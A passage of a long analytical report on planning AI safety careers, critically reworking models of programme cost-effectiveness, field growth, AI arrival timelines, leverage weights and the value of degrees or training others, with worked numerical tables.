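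The student group therefore ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, where the stipends do best. The order of the other three mostly stays the same. A funder who can't decide on a rate can still use the model to compare two undergraduate programmes, but not to choose between undergraduates and people already doing research.

### Guesses, baselines and the code

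The Center called most of the inputs "first-pass guesses". Staff and people who had run such programmes typically supplied them after a moment's thought, and the modellers then adjusted them to be consistent. The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss theirs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism. The relevance weights matter most, since two reasonable views about which topics are useful could change a programme's result by a factor of a thousand. Raising the discount rate from 20% to 30% only reduces the value of research eight years away by a factor of about three.

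Several readers doubted the figures for the NeurIPS social, which imply that an evening event produced about half a QARY per attendee. One reader found that the code raised the relevance of attendees' research by 25%. The code also seemed to divide the total effect by 400 attendees in one place but set expected attendance at about 312 in another.

Another reader asked how the Center knew how many people had changed topic. The modellers replied that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied the Center's own relevance weights. They agreed this was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants. They also argued that the ranking didn't depend much on these guesses, because the programmes' effects on relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while costs per participant differed by about 20. The reader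 wasn't persuaded, because the factor of two was itself a guess.

The Center also compared the programmes with paying someone directly to work on trojans. Funding a scientist for one year at $500,000 works out to 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. Funding a doctoral student for five years at a total of $250,000 works out to 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per million.

A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked how one year of work could count as 84. The modellers replied that they had assumed a researcher with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Those factors multiply to 100, which the discount within the year and slightly lower productivity reduce to 84. For the student, they gave a rough figure of 12.5 (100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for being a student × 5 years × 0.5 for date) and said that more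 exact numbers would lower it to 8.4. But a 20% discount averages about 0.6 over five years, which raises the product to 15. The student's productivity or research time must therefore be well below what the reply suggested.

The weight of 0.1 for doctoral students matters a lot to anyone considering a doctorate. Combined with the weight for career stage, it makes a student midway through a doctorate worth a twentieth of a scientist at their peak. The modellers defended it by noting that few students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as a student. Neither point is strong evidence about a good student, who presumably does more than a tenth of a scientist's work in the year before becoming a scientist. If the funded student counted as half a scientist instead, the five years would come to about 44 QARYs, or 174 per million dollars,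 slightly more than for the scientist.

Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the code and found every ability value set to 1, but nobody replied. If the true value were 1, the funded scientist would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars, slightly fewer than MLSS.

QARYs also count only technical research. They assign no value to the work of a politician or lobbyist, or to the other aims of a programme such as Atlas, which taught rationality as well as AI safety.

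### Use of the model since 2023

The Center doesn't seem to have updated the model. It published the code in its *AI safety cost-effectiveness* repository and invited other organisations to adapt it, but the repository has only three commits (saved sets of changes) and no formal release. One reader asked whether the Center still used the approach, or had changed which programmes it ran because of the results, and got no reply. Apart from the AI Safety Camp estimate, it is hard to find any use of QARYs outside the Center.

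### How fast the field is growing

The field's growth since 2023 can be used to check the crowding argument. A 2025 count of organisations found the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in a similar count in 2022. A curve fitted to the 2025 data shows the technical field growing by 21% a year, which implies a crowding discount of 17% under Cotton-Barratt's rule, close to the Center's figure.

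The true growth rate is probably higher, because the 2025 count assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of staff, which overstates the field's past size. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, which implies a discount of 21%, though the later count also included more organisations. The person who made both counts estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, so the counts may miss people at large companies who work on safety part-time.

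There is no comparable headcount for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and suggested that the people working on safety could perhaps all fit on one transatlantic flight.

The number of safety papers at conferences has grown much faster than headcounts. An AI classifier applied to the titles and abstracts of papers at three leading machine learning conferences found 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it found 999 at two of the conferences, before the third had taken place, and safety's share of accepted papers was 8.3%, up from 1.5% in 2023. If total work is measured in papers, the cumulative total since 2019 more than doubled during 2025, and Cotton-Barratt's rule implies that the value of an extra paper fell by 56% that year.

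That is probably far too high as a general discount. Much of the growth comes from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety, and their papers may have little to do with the most serious risks. The growth is also very uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and only nine were about control, although a lot of safety research never goes to these conferences. Two students with the same training and forecast could therefore face very different amounts of crowding, depending on their research areas.

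Crowding is worst for newcomers who need a mentor. Research fellowships expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, while organisations with money to hire were short of experienced people to supervise them. This shortage supports Lawsen's point that experienced research leads become more useful as the field grows, whereas a fixed 20% discount assumes they become less useful.

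## Choosing one plan across several arrival dates

A student can compare two plans without settling on a discount rate by picking a few possible arrival dates, estimating what each plan would achieve if AI arrived on each of them, and weighting the results by how likely the dates are. Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, proposed a version of this in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). "Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and "~" means "approximately". Kidd had seen many people decide that AGI was coming soon and drop their other plans for research that would be useful only in that case, often without the experience to contribute much.

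### Kidd's procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. For each date, write down the best plan if that date were certain.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Weight each estimate by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

Kidd expected most people without research experience to have different plans for different dates, because a doctorate at a top lab makes most people much better at some parts of research but takes years. Someone averse to risk could choose a plan that achieves something whichever of the three dates is right, or require some minimum impact if AGI arrives in 2027. Kidd also warned people not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already liked.

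The three dates were roughly four, nine and nineteen years away when Kidd wrote. Someone using the same spacing at the end of 2026 would choose about 2030, 2035 and 2045.

### Sprinting or investing

A first-year university student published a worked example of this kind of choice in 2026. One plan is to sprint by learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment as soon as possible. The other is to invest by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping to bring other people into the field. The student considered only short and medium timelines, thought them equally likely, and measured impact in arbitrary units.

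| Plan | Payoff, short timelines | Payoff, medium timelines | Expected payoff at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing has a much higher expected payoff. Sprinting becomes the better choice only if the probability of short timelines is above about 91%. If that probability is p, sprinting has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p) and investing has one of 50(1 − p). The two are equal when 5p = 48(1 − p), which gives p = 48 ÷ 53.

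The student said that the numbers were made up and that readers should try their own. The 50, which is the payoff from investing under medium timelines, matters most. If that payoff is M, the break-even probability is (M − 2) ÷ (M + 3).

| Payoff from investing, medium timelines | Expected payoff from investing at even odds | Probability of short timelines at which sprinting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
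| 50 | 25 | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 38% |

At even odds, investing is better only if M is above 7. Someone who is 80% confident in short timelines should invest if M is 50 and sprint if it is 10. So the example shows that a large enough payoff can outweigh a low probability, but not that students should invest.

A payoff of 50 is 25 times what the sprinter achieves under the same timelines. That is within Todd's range of 10 to 100 times, but Todd was comparing a senior official with a new graduate. If training only doubled what the person achieved under medium timelines, M would be 4 and sprinting would break even at 29%.

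The sprinter's 2 also looks low, because whatever sprinters achieve in the first few years is still there if AI arrives later, and they can keep working. The student chose 2 because sprinters use up their savings and never build deep foundations. Raising the 2 to 5 barely changes the break-even probability when M is 50 (it falls to 90%), but lowers it from 62% to 50% when M is 10.

### Adding up each plan's payoff

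The student counted what each plan would achieve under both timelines. Someone who followed Kidd's fourth step literally would count each plan only at the date it suits best. That can give the wrong answer, because a plan for one date usually achieves something at the others too.

The two invented careers from the start of the report show how to choose one plan across several arrival dates. The fast route has one year at half output. The doctorate takes five years at a fifth of full output and raises later output by half. The table shows how many full-output researcher-years each career has completed when AI arrives, and its probabilities are chosen for illustration.

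| AI arrives after | Probability | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 years | 40% | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 19 years | 20% | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Expected total | | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The fast route is better for the first two dates, where it scores 1.4 (40% of 3.5) and 3.4. The doctorate is better for the last date, where it scores 4.4. Under the literal rule, the student should take the doctorate, but the fast route achieves 13% more over all three dates. The literal rule goes wrong because every plan has more time to produce results if AI arrives late, but the rule counts that extra time only for the plan that is best for the late date.

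The sound way to compare plans is to add up each plan's payoffs across all the arrival dates, weighted by the probability of each date. With a separate date for every year, this gives the same result as multiplying each year's output by that year's survival probability and summing, provided that a unit of research is worth the same whenever AI arrives. If leverage differs between dates, the payoffs need adjusting before they are added up.

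Payoffs calculated from years of research also differ greatly from the student's. After nine years, the doctorate is still behind the fast route. For the doctorate to be 25 times ahead by then, each of the four years after it would have to be worth about 53 years of full output. An influential discovery or a senior government post might be worth that much, but ordinary research skills are not.

Most real plans have some value whenever AI arrives. As Lawsen pointed out, doctoral students publish research, so the investor's value of zero is probably too low. Forethought similarly notes that sprinting, or direct work aimed at early arrival, builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. It also notes that some work for late arrival needs to start now, so people can't always wait until they know more.

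On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd discussed three scenarios: AGI in about 2028–2030, AGI a few years later, and a plateau that might last several decades. Todd thought people should generally aim for a date slightly later than the earliest scenario, because their ability to help grows with time while their leverage falls. Younger people, who have more to gain from training, should aim later than people with established careers. Todd placed the best year where the ability and leverage curves cross, but that point depends on the units used. The best year is the one with the highest product of ability, leverage, and the probability that AGI arrives that year. A plan aimed at that year should also be judged by how well it would work if AGI arrived in other years.

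### The risk of making no difference

Kidd's advice for risk-averse people can make the overall result worse. Risk aversion can mean aversion to the world turning out badly, or to one's own career making no difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that the second kind can conflict with benevolence.

In one of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project is certain to save two lives but does a small harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both of them choose it, exactly one will succeed. Someone who strongly dislikes the prospect of achieving nothing will choose the safe project. If both do, they save four lives and do two small harms, when they could have saved four lives for certain and done no harm by both choosing the risky project.

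Two students planning for AI could be in the same position. Suppose one prepares for early arrival and the other for late arrival. Whoever is right achieves 4 and the other achieves nothing, so their total is 4 whether AI arrives early or late. If both instead follow a blended plan that achieves 1.9 at either date, each is sure to achieve something, but their total falls to 3.8.

A blended plan may still have the highest expected payoff, for instance if research aimed at early arrival also teaches skills useful later, a possibility Kidd mentions. Greaves and colleagues also allow for motives other than benevolence, such as wanting a meaningful life. A student can reasonably accept a lower expected impact in return for more certainty of having helped, but should recognise that this is a personal preference.

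### Disputed inputs

Commenters on Kidd's post questioned several of the inputs. One thought people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few researchers had contributed within their first year and several respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. The researchers who contributed that early, however, generally had machine learning backgrounds. Another commenter thought people who choose research greatly underestimate what they could do before an early arrival, especially in governance or outreach.

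If they are right, the sprinter's payoff of 5 under short timelines is too low. Doubling it to 10 lowers the break-even probability from 91% to 83% if investing pays 50, and from 62% to 44% if it pays 10.

Kidd's later experience partly supports both sides. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, Kidd said that 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree, but that fellows with previous research experience do much better on average. Kidd also called staying in academia through a doctorate a strong option for many people. At the time, Kidd's median estimate for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, was around 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028.

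The commenter who thought newcomers could contribute quickly also wanted people to allow for crowding, because one researcher seemed more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. On Cotton-Barratt's rule, if total work grew as fast as headcount, an extra unit of research would be worth a fifth as much after that growth. The investor works mostly after the growth, so a payoff of 50 would become 10. If the sprinter's payoffs came from work done before the field grew, this would lower the break-even probability to about 62%.

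A commenter who thought AGI would probably arrive within five years asked why Kidd had not used 2024, 2026 and 2028, and worried that Kidd's later dates would mislead people into not helping at all. Kidd replied that the original three dates were a good default given opinion in the community, but people could choose others.

Differences in arrival date matter most around the end of training. In the illustration, if AI arrives after six years, the slow route has produced 2.5 researcher-years and the fast route 5.5. If AI arrives after nine years, the totals are 7 and 8.5. Someone who uses nine years to represent the whole range from five to twelve can easily misjudge the value of a doctorate.

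Another commenter described someone who would have eight times as much impact under long timelines but thought short ones seven times as likely. Kidd's procedure favours the plan for long timelines, though this person gives them a probability of only one in eight. The commenter expected the resulting cognitive dissonance to be counterproductive. The plan's advantage in expected impact is only 8 to 7, and nobody can estimate their own impact that precisely, so the choice should probably depend on motivation and personal fit.

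Kidd also asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed the procedure. The same commenter replied that if it led everyone to take a doctorate, the field would produce less research now, and other machine learning researchers would have less to engage with. But there would also be less low-quality research, and doctoral students' papers might attract more academics to the field.

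Each person's payoffs therefore depend on what others choose. If most newcomers are training for late arrival, the sprinter's payoff should rise, because one more person who is ready early will probably achieve more. A student can allow for this by finding out what others are doing. Dividing a whole field's training budget is a separate problem.

### Revising the plan

So far, the student has made one choice and kept to it. Kidd recommended revisiting the plan often, and a commenter suggested comparing policies instead of fixed plans. One policy would be to act as if AGI will arrive by 2027, then reconsider if it hasn't.

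The value of being able to change course depends on how much training adds. Suppose the sprinter in the student's example sees that AI hasn't arrived, starts training, and still achieves half the investor's payoff of 50. The sprinter's payoff under medium timelines then rises from 2 to 25, and the break-even probability falls from 91% to 83%.

In the two-career illustration, changing course adds much less. Someone who works for four years, learns that AI is another 15 years away and then takes a doctorate completes 19.5 researcher-years instead of 18.5. If AI is only five years away at that point, the doctorate would end just as AI arrives, so the person should keep working.

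People also need evidence to revise a plan, and some plans produce more of it than others. A commenter pointed out that someone who acts as if one date were certain has no reason to look for evidence about other dates, or about how much they could achieve if AI arrived on those dates. Kidd agreed and suggested thinking in terms of exploring and exploiting, which means trying out options for a while and then committing to the best.

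Another commenter estimated how long to explore options before committing to one, using a standard rule that gives exploration the first 1/e (about 37%) of the available time. With 15 years until the commenter's median date for AGI, that gave five or six years. But counting earlier work as a software engineer as exploration left about three more years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. The rule also treats the median as a deadline, so its answer isn't reliable here.

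A short trial is a quicker way to get some of the evidence. One commenter advised people who expect to be great researchers in ten years, but have never tried research, to do an internship or publish something before starting graduate school. A few months of research can help a student judge how much they could contribute now and how much more after training, though it won't show when AI will arrive.

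## A master's degree and the years in which decisions matter most

The models so far depend on when transformative AI will arrive, and most of them treat research as worthless after that. In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), Levin argues that people planning careers should instead ask when the most important decisions about AI will come, and how much their own work could affect those decisions. Levin's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree comes out as good as starting work, slightly better or much worse, depending on how the student values future years.

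The student would study from January 2027 to December 2028, and would then have 40% more impact each year than someone who had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. Levin assumes that this advantage disappears after 2036, when the rest of the person's CV matters more, and that impact is otherwise the same every year. The same arithmetic applies to a research degree that takes two years, yields no useful research in that time and raises later output by 40%.

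### One date or a distribution

Levin found that the master's degree comes out barely ahead of starting work in January 2027 when AI's arrival date is modelled as a distribution. Levin presents treating the median date as certain as a tempting mistake, and it makes the two options look equal. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, someone who started work in January 2027 would get seven years, and the graduate would get five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven.

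How well a master's degree does depends on the shape of the distribution of AI arrival dates. The table compares three distributions, each with a median at the end of 2033. It counts years of work up to 2036, including a year only if AI has not arrived by the end of it.

| Annual chance in 2027–2028 | Annual chance from 2029 | Without the degree | With the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6.25 | 6.16 |
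| 9.4% | 9.4% | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| 15% | 7% | 5.78 | 5.89 |

A high risk in the first two years strengthens the case for the degree, because it mostly reduces the value of the work the student gives up. But the gap never exceeds 2%, far less than the uncertainty about the 40%.

### When the decisions come

Levin then drops the arrival date. Some important decisions about AI have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after the development of AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity avoids extinction, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and expand civilisation. Levin therefore spreads "decision importance" over time, giving each period a share based on how much its decisions matter for AI's effect on the future.

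The shares come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They are 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Much of the importance therefore falls well after March 2031, Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of AI research and development.

These totals are reconstructed from the inputs in Levin's post. Someone who skips the degree scores 100. A graduate loses the 15 points before 2029 but gains 40% on the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which adds 18 points, for a total of 103. The degree breaks even if that gain is 33% (15 ÷ 45).

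Levin says that the degree now wins more decisively because the years after it are more important than the years it takes up. Those later years are more important in total, but less important individually. If the whole 15% falls in 2027 and 2028, each of those years holds 7.5% of the importance, compared with 6.25% for each year in 2029–2032 and 5% for each year in 2033–2036. The degree wins because it takes only two years and helps for the next eight. The margin is also thin, since moving three percentage points from the period after 2036 to the period before 2029 would produce another tie.

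### Adding leverage

Levin adjusts for leverage because one more person can sometimes do little about the important decisions made in a period. Levin gives two reasons, both taken from Greenblatt, why leverage should be higher if the critical period comes soon. The first is that the problem will be more neglected, whereas with more time many more people will work on it, including world leaders, and existing projects will have longer to produce results. The second is that an early critical period is easier to plan for, since people already have a good idea which companies, countries, techniques and politicians would be involved.

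Levin gives the period before 2029 three times the weight of 2029–2036, and the period after 2036 a third of that weight. Levin then multiplies the shares of decision importance by these weights, rescales the results to total 100, and calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Graduate's score | After leverage weights | Graduate's score |
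|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 24 | 34 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 19 | 27 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | 100 | 74 |

The degree now falls far short of breaking even, which would require it to double the student's later impact. Even if the 40% advantage lasted forever, the break-even gain would still be 77%.

Only the early leverage weight affects the choice. The degree makes no difference after 2036, so the weight of 1/3 on those years changes both totals by the same amount. With the two middle periods weighted at 1, the break-even gain is a third of the early weight. An early weight of 3 therefore requires a gain of 100%, and a gain of 40% is enough only if the early weight is 1.2 or less.

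Levin adapted the weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. The weights may be totally wrong, Levin says, but the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as the arguments for lower ones. Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's, and suspects that the field's current balance between short and long timelines is about right. A degree is also fairly flexible, because a graduate can respond to the world as it is in 2029. Research aimed specifically at late arrival is riskier, because the researcher has to guess now what AI development will look like then.

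The sum needs changing for researchers because it counts each year's work only towards decisions made in the same period. That suits a government adviser better than a scientist whose findings from 2027 might inform a decision in 2035. Suppose, for illustration, that every decision draws on all the work a person has done by then, and that decisions after 2036 draw on the work done by the end of 2036. The degree then scores 102 before the leverage weights are applied and 88 after, compared with 100 without the degree. The break-even gain with leverage falls from 100% to 58%. The degree scores better under this assumption because much of the value of early work now comes from later decisions, and the graduate has time to catch up before many of them.

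### Is work worthless after AI arrives?

Weighting work by the importance of the decisions it informs also gives value to work that the earlier models ignore. If AI arrives around 2031, most of the decisions in Levin's last two periods come afterwards, so the case for the degree depends partly on how much those decisions count. Suppose AI has arrived by the start of 2033 and human work after that is worth a tenth as much. Before any leverage weights are applied, the gain needed for the degree to break even rises from 33% to 56%, so a gain of 40% is no longer enough.

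*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the period in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, gives control of resources in space as an example of a question that may still be open during that period. The first country or company to exploit these resources could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance, and international agreements made far enough in advance might prevent a race. Forethought, which published the paper, recommends starting early to design institutions for claims to these resources and for the rights of digital beings. Someone who does this work in 2028 could influence a decision made years after transformative AI arrives.

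But human researchers may not have much to do even when important decisions are being made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that AI systems could outperform people at reasoning about ethics and strategy. Research done before arrival, which may still be useful afterwards, is therefore worth considering separately from research that a person does after arrival in competition with AI.

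The case for research done beforehand is stronger. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI can take up research that humans would have needed decades to finish. Even a very incomplete research programme gives people something to direct the AI towards, and without it they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theoretical subjects far from practical use, such as decision theory.

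Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about how much would survive the handover. One pointed out that AI agents have to be told to pursue a research programme, or choose to, so they may not pursue one that AI company leaders don't respect. Another replied that researchers outside the companies could direct publicly available models themselves. A third doubted this, because the companies have far more computing power and might keep most of it for their own research. A fourth thought that short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful, and worried that a flawed programme might misdirect the AI.

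If Nesov is right, the effect on training is mixed. Work done in 2027 and 2028 has a longer useful life, so someone who spends those years as a student gives up more. But the reader who raised the problem of getting programmes adopted also expected a period in which AI is good at carrying out research and poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and people without recognised credentials would be less likely to get those jobs, so a degree might be worth more then than it is now.

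One economic model suggests that work done after arrival will have some value, but not much. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. People still earn wages because their work frees computing power for other uses, but a wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If $10,000 of computing could do a year of a researcher's work, the researcher would add at most about $10,000 of value that year. Training would raise that ceiling only if it let the researcher do work that takes more computing to reproduce.

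In Restrepo's model, the human share of total output falls towards zero as computing power grows. The model describes the long run and measures work by its contribution to the economy, so it is of little use for estimating a safety researcher's influence in the first few years after arrival. It does suggest that "worthless" is too strong, and that counting the graduate's work at full value up to 2036 is probably too generous.

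### Are short timelines really higher-leverage?

Levin's threefold weight matters more than any of this. Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, is a useful test of that weight. It compares three dates by which AI research and development might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

The note accepts much of the case for short timelines, including the argument from neglect. It adds that the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher if automation comes early, which leaves more risk that a person could prevent. The risk would be higher partly because progress afterwards would be faster. Many of the best safety methods work less well if capabilities jump quickly, because they use weaker, trusted models to monitor and restrain stronger ones.

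Access to the people building AI may also depend on when it arrives. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an earlier forum discussion, noted that if AI comes soon, some people concerned about safety will already be working for its developers, whereas later a less sympathetic company or a national government might be in charge.

Forethought also lists several opposing considerations. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. After eight more years it could have two to six times its present resources, although crowding would reduce the value of each extra member. It would also understand the problem better because of progress in science, philosophy and security. And if progress after automation is slower, there may be a period when safety organisations can use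 large numbers of reliably controlled AI systems as researchers.

The note's most distinctive argument concerns the value of preventing a takeover, which is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the future without one. That future could still go badly if a handful of people seized power, a war or pandemic wrecked civilisation, or society committed itself to the wrong values. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding these outcomes and multiplied them together.

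| Full automation by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A value of 1 would mean that all of these failures were certain to be avoided. The two estimates differ by a factor of about four or five, but both make the future worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. The main reason for the lower value in 2027 is the risk of extreme concentration of power. In 2045 it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (Taylor's own inputs multiply to 0.16 for 2045, not 0.14, which makes the fall after 2035 somewhat smaller.)

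These estimates are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They consider the estimates less important than the general point that the value of the future matters as well as the size of the risk reduction.

Even taken at face value, the estimates don't make Levin's degree worthwhile. Suppose the weight of 3 measures only how much more takeover risk a person can remove before 2029, and that both middle periods count as medium timelines. Dividing 3 by Taylor's ratio of 1.29 gives an early weight of 2.3, and dividing it by MacAskill's 1.54 gives 1.9. The break-even gain then falls from 100% to 78% with Taylor's ratio or 65% with MacAskill's, both still above the 40% that the degree offers.

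However, the answer can depend on the purpose of the work. Forethought favors long timelines for work on improving the future because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in them and benefit from the improvement. A policy student who wants to prevent AI-assisted coups, for example, might use an early weight below 1. The table shows the effect on Levin's degree, with the other weights unchanged.

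| Weight before 2029 | Break-even gain | Score with the degree (100 without) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 116 |
| 1 | 33% | 104 |
| 2 | 67% | 86 |
| 3 | 100% | 74 |

Two students who agree on when AI will arrive could still use opposite leverage weights if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines, and should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may think that only long timelines offer a good chance of success.

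### Who can use the early years

Forethought recommends different dates for different people. By its estimates, a person working to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in 2027 than in 2035. It finds this plausible for researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully with little time to start projects or train people.

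Delaney reaches a similar view about individuals. Delaney leans towards planning for AI to arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which there is a 30% chance that it has arrived. But people in AI companies and key government posts should plan for earlier dates, and high-school students for later ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

Someone deciding whether to take a master's usually falls between these groups. In Levin's example, a new entrant has full impact from the first day of work, as well as the threefold leverage of the early period. That seems to overstate the value of an entry-level job. Newcomers have to learn the basics first, as Lawsen noted, and a policy assistant in their first job may have little access to the people making urgent decisions.

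If the newcomer works at half of full impact in 2027 and 2028, and the degree replaces this period of learning, the student gives up half as much. The break-even gain with Levin's leverage weights then falls from 100% to 50%. Dividing by Taylor's or MacAskill's ratio as well lowers it to 39% or 32%, so the degree with a 40% gain now comes out slightly ahead.

Lawsen also stressed that research students can do useful research while they study. If a master's student produces as much in those two years as a newcomer would in a first job, the degree doesn't delay their contribution, and any later gain makes it worthwhile however much weight the early years deserve. Applicants can learn more about how much they would produce during the degree by asking a prospective supervisor than by reading another forecast.

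## Training that compounds: Toby Ord's essays of 2014 and 2026

Most of the calculations so far count only the research that a trained person goes on to do. Some people train others instead, who may train more people in turn. The return on that work depends much more on when AI arrives, because it keeps growing until then. Toby Ord argued in 2014 that this kind of work should come early and most specialist research late. By 2026, when Ord returned to the subject, the expected wait for AI was much shorter.

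### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when people should do work that lowers the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later learn that policy work mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

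Four other effects favour starting early. One is course setting, which means changing the direction of a whole effort. An earlier change means less work in the wrong direction. Another is self-improvement. A degree, for example, is worth more early in a career because there are more years in which to use it. Ord counts only lasting improvements that need little upkeep.

Growth means work that increases the amount of work people can do later. Invested money might double in two or three decades. A movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached most of the people who are easy to interest. Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

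The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first is up, and some research may also need a long chain of results that extra people can't shorten much. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

In these terms, a student's own training is self-improvement and training other people is growth. Nearsightedness harms both less than it harms specialist research, because skilled people can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. But this depends on the training. A doctoral student who learns to design good experiments can use that skill anywhere, while a thesis about one kind of AI system may be out of date before the student finishes it.

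Ord concluded that career advice might need to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Some research still had to come early, to check whether the risk was credible and to earn academic respect. A commenter wanted more early research, arguing that a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like talking about research. The commenter also pointed out that movements disband and people lose interest, which is a reason to use their labour while it is available.

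### The tenfold guesses and their horizon

Ord roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later.

Both guesses assumed a long wait. In a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. From these dates, Ord estimated that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

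The penalty for doing research early is smaller when the wait is shorter. If the value of research rises tenfold over 25 to 35 years at a steady rate, it rises by 7–10% a year. At that rate, waiting five years makes the research only about 40–60% more valuable.

The pace may not be steady, because a single invention can change what researchers need to study. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Anyone who worked out detailed safety methods in 2014 had a good chance of designing them for the wrong kind of AI, so nearsightedness was probably a serious problem then.

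### When training others pays off

An invented example shows how the return from growth depends on the arrival date. A researcher gives up one year of research to train one person who would not otherwise have joined the field. The trainee starts producing research three years after the training begins. In one version, the trainee never trains anybody. In the other, the trainee's group grows by 20% a year once the trainee starts producing research, as its members recruit and train more people. The table counts full-output researcher-years.

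| AI arrives after | Research given up | Research gained, no further training | Research gained, 20% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 years | 1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 20 years | 1 | 17 | 106 |

If AI arrives after three years, the whole investment is lost, because the trainee has only just become useful. If it arrives after four, the investment breaks even. After eight years, the investment has returned several times what was put in, but mostly through the trainee's own research. Compounding produces most of the return only in the last row of the table, which is also where the return is similar to Ord's hundred hours for one.

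The figure of 106 researcher-years overstates the benefit of late arrival, because under Cotton-Barratt's rule an extra researcher-year is worth less the more work the field has done by the time AI arrives. If the field's total work also grows by 20% a year, it will be about nine times as large after 20 years as after eight. The 106 researcher-years would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much as the 7.4.

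The same adjustment makes the year of research most valuable if AI comes after three years, when the field has done the least work. But if the three dates are equally likely, the year of training is worth about five times as much as the year of research. Research is worth more only if arrival after three years is more than about 79% likely, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two dates.

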